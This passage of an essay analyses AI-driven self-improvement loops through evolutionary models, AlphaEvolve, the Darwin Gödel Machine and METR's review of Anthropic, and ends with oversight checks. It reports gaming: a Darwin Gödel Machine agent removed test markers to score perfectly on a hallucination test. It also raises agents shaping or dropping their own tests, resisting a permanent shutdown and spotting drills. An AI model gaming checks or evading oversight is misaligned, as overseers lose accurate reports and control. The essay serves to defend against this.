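Only the Darwinian population adapts more slowly when the right behaviour starts out rare. If one individual in 10,000 has it, its descendants have to multiply for a long time before they affect the average. Each tenfold reduction in their starting share adds about ln(10)/Δ generations, where Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. If no individual starts with the right behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search don't depend on a rare lineage growing, because they improve the majority directly.

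Lo and Zhao simulated a change in the best behaviour from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 already adapted, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. The Darwinian population took about 145 generations to reduce its regret to 1% of the starting value, and the Lamarckian population took 22. Agent-directed evolution took 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten.

More variants help because the best of ten random attempts is usually better than the best of two. But no variant in this simulation can close more than half of the gap, so the benefit soon levels off. If a variant could close the whole gap, the gain from search would be proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. An agent will stop sooner if each attempt uses resources. When a variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, trying five variants uses the fewest resources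 overall in the simulated case. If the agent learns much faster, with λ = 0.6, that number falls to two.

Learning beats selection in the long run only if λ, the share of the gap closed in each generation, is greater than 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 7.8% in the simulation. With λ = 0.01, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to adapt, longer than the Darwinian one. Slow learning can hold adaptation back because it makes the lineages more alike, which leaves selection less variation to act on. Search always adds to the long-run rate of learning, so when λ passes the threshold, agent-directed evolution is fastest, Lamarckian second and Darwinian last. Lo and Zhao prove this ranking for adaptation times only when the target is strict enough.

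The agent in this model has less foresight than the word "agent" suggests. It plans only when it chooses n, by predicting the cost of different values and picking the one with the lowest. The variants themselves are produced at random, and the evaluator keeps the best one. Because the agent needs so little foresight, the analysis is relevant to a wider range of loops, and an ordinary training run with a strong search method could behave in much the same way. However, the model assumes that every variant moves towards the target, which makes search look more effective than it really is.

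### Faster in the wrong direction

Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 covers an evaluator with the wrong target, where so far the target has been right. Search and learning then move behaviour towards the wrong target, and regret measured against that target falls exactly as quickly as it would if the target were correct. Adding variants still makes it fall faster. But the true regret settles at a positive value that depends only on how far the evaluator's target is from the right behaviour.

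Suppose the best behaviour used to be 0.6 and is now 0.7, while the evaluator's target is 0.5. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 again, the typical path of a lineage that starts at 0.6 is:

| Generation | Behaviour, one variant | True regret (nats) | Behaviour, ten variants | True regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.022 | 0.600 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.544 | 0.051 | 0.524 | 0.064 |
| 5 | 0.513 | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.080 |
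| Long run | 0.500 | 0.082 | 0.500 | 0.082 |

The evaluator would record steady improvement, with its own measure of regret falling from 0.020 towards zero, while the lineage's losses in the real environment nearly quadrupled. Using ten variants only gets the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner, and from then on it loses about 0.082 nats per generation, however fast the search.

In the model, selection on real outcomes eventually corrects the mistake. The lineage that behaves correctly grows about 8.6% faster than the one that has settled at 0.5. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs about 112 generations to catch up. A smaller mistake takes longer to correct because the correct lineage has a smaller advantage. With a target of 0.65, catching up would take about 1,600 generations.

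The correction also leaves the population about 10,000 times smaller than it would have been if everyone had been right at the start. Almost everyone in the final population is descended from the one individual in 10,000 who was right.

A loop scored only by its own tests has no such correction. In the model, correction requires a lineage with the right behaviour and real outcomes that determine which lineages reproduce. A developer who keeps retraining a single defender on the loop's own tests has neither, so if those tests reward the wrong behaviour, the next round will reward it again.

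Real outcomes may still influence the loop from outside. Users complain or leave, criminals find attacks that the tests missed, and a rival may sell a safer model. But customers rarely see a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, and they also care about price and ability. Rival companies may use the same flawed tests. Some failures would be too serious to allow even once. So competition is a poor substitute for testing against something other than the loop's own scores.

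### How far AI already directs such loops

AI systems already propose many of the changes in such loops, while people still set most of the targets. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores the results. The rewriting is a form of directed variation, because the model can partly predict which changes might help, although the paper compares the process to natural selection.

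AlphaEvolve's user typically supplies the evaluator. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a programmer provides instructions, a starting program and the evaluator, and only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. Choosing what to score can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. By this evidence, AlphaEvolve works more like breeding than like a planner with its own aims.

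The Darwin Gödel Machine gives AI a larger role. Its name refers to a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that changes its own code and tests the result instead. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers that have few offspring.
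2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent takes a coding test.
4. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is low.

After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20%. It did worse without the archive or without self-modification. The archive lets it get through a temporary dip in performance without predicting what comes after, because a poor agent always has some chance of becoming a parent.

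Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the weights of the language models they ran on, the rules of the archive or the way the program picked parents. But these limits weren't enough. Lo and Zhao recount that one agent was tested for hallucinated tool use, which means reporting the use of a tool that it never ran. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on. The measured improvement was false, but this doesn't prove that the agent planned to cheat, since a blind deletion would have earned the same score.

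Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a successor called Hyperagents can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates the promise of whole branches of the family tree instead of single agents. This looks further ahead, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants.

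The best public evidence on AI research inside a leading company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress on a combined measure of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

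Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers' work by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers also need computers for their experiments, and that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough and very uncertain estimate is a tenfold speed-up of research labour. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold.

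METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of this. People therefore still direct Anthropic's research, with AI doing a growing share of the work. The assessment covers AI research in general and doesn't measure how much of any red-team loop AI runs, but it makes an agent-run loop look possible soon. It also measures progress on well-specified tasks, where a wrong target is easiest to avoid, and deciding what a safe defender should do is much less well specified.

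### Foresight as a safeguard

Foresight can also make a loop safer. Trees competing for light can't agree to stay short, even though they would all leave more seedlings if they did. People who foresee a similar race can at least try to stop it. A planner can also accept a worse score now to get a better test, which a process that follows the score would never do.

The agent in Lo and Zhao's model never notices its mistake because it receives only the evaluator's verdicts. Suppose instead that staff compare the loop with real outcomes every ten generations and correct the target when the two disagree. A lineage stuck at 0.5 would lose about 0.82 nats before the correction, leaving it at 44% of the size it could have reached. That loss is serious, but far better than waiting for one individual in 10,000 to replace everyone else. If the loop runs twice as fast and the review schedule stays the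 same, twenty generations pass between reviews and the lineage falls to 19% of its potential size.

An AI model that reads every log could spot a missing marker or a strange pattern of failures long before a person would. But the same ability would help an agent predict what its overseers will notice. Foresight protects the developer if the person or model that has it is also working toward the right outcome, or if someone else with foresight is watching.

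Seeing a problem coming doesn't ensure that anyone will stop. Some leaders of AI companies have plenty of foresight and a good deal of control, and they still think they need help to stop. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recalls that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its own successors. Amodei and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence also signed a joint statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Clark, which says that society may need the option to buy time and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

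### Checks for a planning loop

The developer should know who can change the target, which includes the written goal, the reward, the graders, the mix of tests and the rule for choosing which model to release. If an agent can edit any of these, it can change the target without touching the safety policy. This can happen easily, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the agent could change markers that were part of the test. It would be safer to keep the tests and their logs on a system that the agent can't write to, and to require a named person to approve every change.

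Evaluators should also be independent, and METR's reviews of Anthropic show what independent evaluators can find. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use offered little evidence about the overall risk.

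But this independence had limits. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens for its work. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. So when judging an evaluator, it helps to ask who chooses what they see, who can stop them publishing, and who can end their access, as well as who pays them.

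Independent tests also have to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A loop that nobody has ever stopped may be hard to stop. Staff should practise halting it without notice, at different stages, and then check for jobs still running, copied weights and passwords that still work. Some of these drills should look permanent, because an agent that complies with a week's pause may still resist the end of its project. Good behaviour in a drill is weaker evidence if the agent can tell that it is a drill.

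Staff will also hesitate to stop the loop if stopping it leaves users unprotected. A developer can prepare by keeping an older, approved defender ready, along with stricter filters to switch on while the loop is down. Lo and Zhao argue that human oversight must include the power to reject unsafe changes, redirect development and intervene, and that people may sometimes have to slow or suspend self-improvement. Staff also need to know how to restart the service without the agent, or these measures will be of little use.

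Finally, staff should look for signs that the loop is shaping its own tests. Reporting the attack success rate separately for each kind of attack would have exposed the agent that filled its tests with emails, because the rate for voice attacks would still have been 20%. Running the old tests alongside the new ones for several rounds would catch subtler changes to the tests.

It also helps to record which tests an agent asks to remove. Suppose a defender fails 20 of 200 tests and the agent asks to drop ten. If its choices had nothing to do with the results, we would expect about one failed test among the ten, so eight would be suspicious. OpenAI dropped two injection tests because recent models passed them almost perfectly, which is the opposite pattern. An agent may have a good reason to remove a failed test, such as a broken grader, but somebody outside the loop should check the grader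 before the test is removed.
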